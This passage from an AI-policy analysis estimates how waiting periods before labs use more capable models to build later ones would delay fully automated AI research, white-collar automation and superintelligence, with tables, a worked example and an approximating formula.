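Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In annawang's design for such a rule, a lab files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor and then uses the model only for safety testing until the wait ends. The lab can keep training it in the meantime. That avoids the overhang and doesn't discourage the lab from submitting intermediate versions for testing.

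Lifland estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait at every model | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
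|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

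Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other.

The pass-through for the 60-day wait isn't comparable with that for the late training run, because the run is late once and the wait applies again to every new model. Dividing the 126-day delay by one 60-day wait gives 2.1, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for the late run. If a lab trained ten models before the milestone, its 14-day waits would total 140 days, and a four-week delay would be a fifth of that.

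Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because research continues with the best model whose waiting period is over, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one. Suppose each new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the last, and each takes 180 days of research at Model 1's speed. The table shows the day the lab finishes each model.

| Model | No waits | 60-day wait for Model 2 only | 60-day wait for every model |
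|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Model 3 | 300 | 320 | 320 |
| Model 4 | 380 | 400 | 420 |
| Model 5 | 433 | 453 | 493 |

While Model 2 waits, Model 1 does two thirds as much work as Model 2 would have, so the lab loses only 20 of the 60 days. The example assumes no outside growth, so Models 3, 4 and 5 all come 20 days late. If every model has to wait, the delay grows to 60 days by Model 5.

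Real labs make many small improvements instead of a few big ones. Each wait then costs less, because the old model is nearly as good as the new one, but there are more waits. In the limit of very small steps, the total delay is approximately

total delay = length of the wait × ln(final research speed / initial research speed)

where both speeds are those of the field without waits. If AI made research ten times faster on the way to a milestone, the logarithm would be 2.3. A 14-day wait would delay the milestone by 32 days and a 60-day wait by 138, not far from the simulated 37 and 126.

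This comparison is rough, because the tenfold speedup is invented and the formula ignores outside growth. It also overstates the time lost to long waits, because they slow the field, and a 60-day-old model is less out of date in a slower field. This may be why the 60-day wait loses 2.1 days for each day of waiting in Gould and Bostock's results, while the 14-day wait loses 2.6.

### Do the results apply to early ideas?

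Outside growth shrinks small delays and small leads alike, so this part of the simulations carries over to early ideas.

The 5–7% doesn't apply as easily to early advances. Anthropic's researchers lost almost no knowledge by training a model six weeks late, because they could keep looking for ideas in the meantime. The reverse would be to start the run six weeks early, with the algorithms available at the time. The lab would get a new model sooner, but a weaker one, and later milestones might again move by only a few days. So the result is better evidence about early training runs, and perhaps early product launches, than about early ideas. Karnofsky made a similar argument about the release of ChatGPT.

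In the example with five models, an idea that saves 60 days of Model 1's research brings Model 2 and all later models forward by 60 days. The 60-day wait for Model 2 delays the later models by only 20 days. The idea has the larger effect because the old model can't make up for the missing work. If only Model 5 needs the idea, it saves 18 days, because Model 4 would have done that work 3.4 times faster.

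Labs can absorb a delay in some ideas the same way they absorb a wait for a new model. A lab that doesn't yet have a better research tool keeps using the old one, so the pass-through depends on how good the next-best tool is. It is small if the new tool is only slightly better, but reaches two thirds if the new tool makes research three times faster.

The six-week delay may also understate the effect of an early idea that attracts money. The AI Futures Project's model keeps computing power on a fixed schedule, so it leaves out any extra chips that investors order because of a discovery. ronbodkin thinks a fixed schedule is reasonable for about two years, unless the market crashes, and it is probably harmless for a six-week delay.
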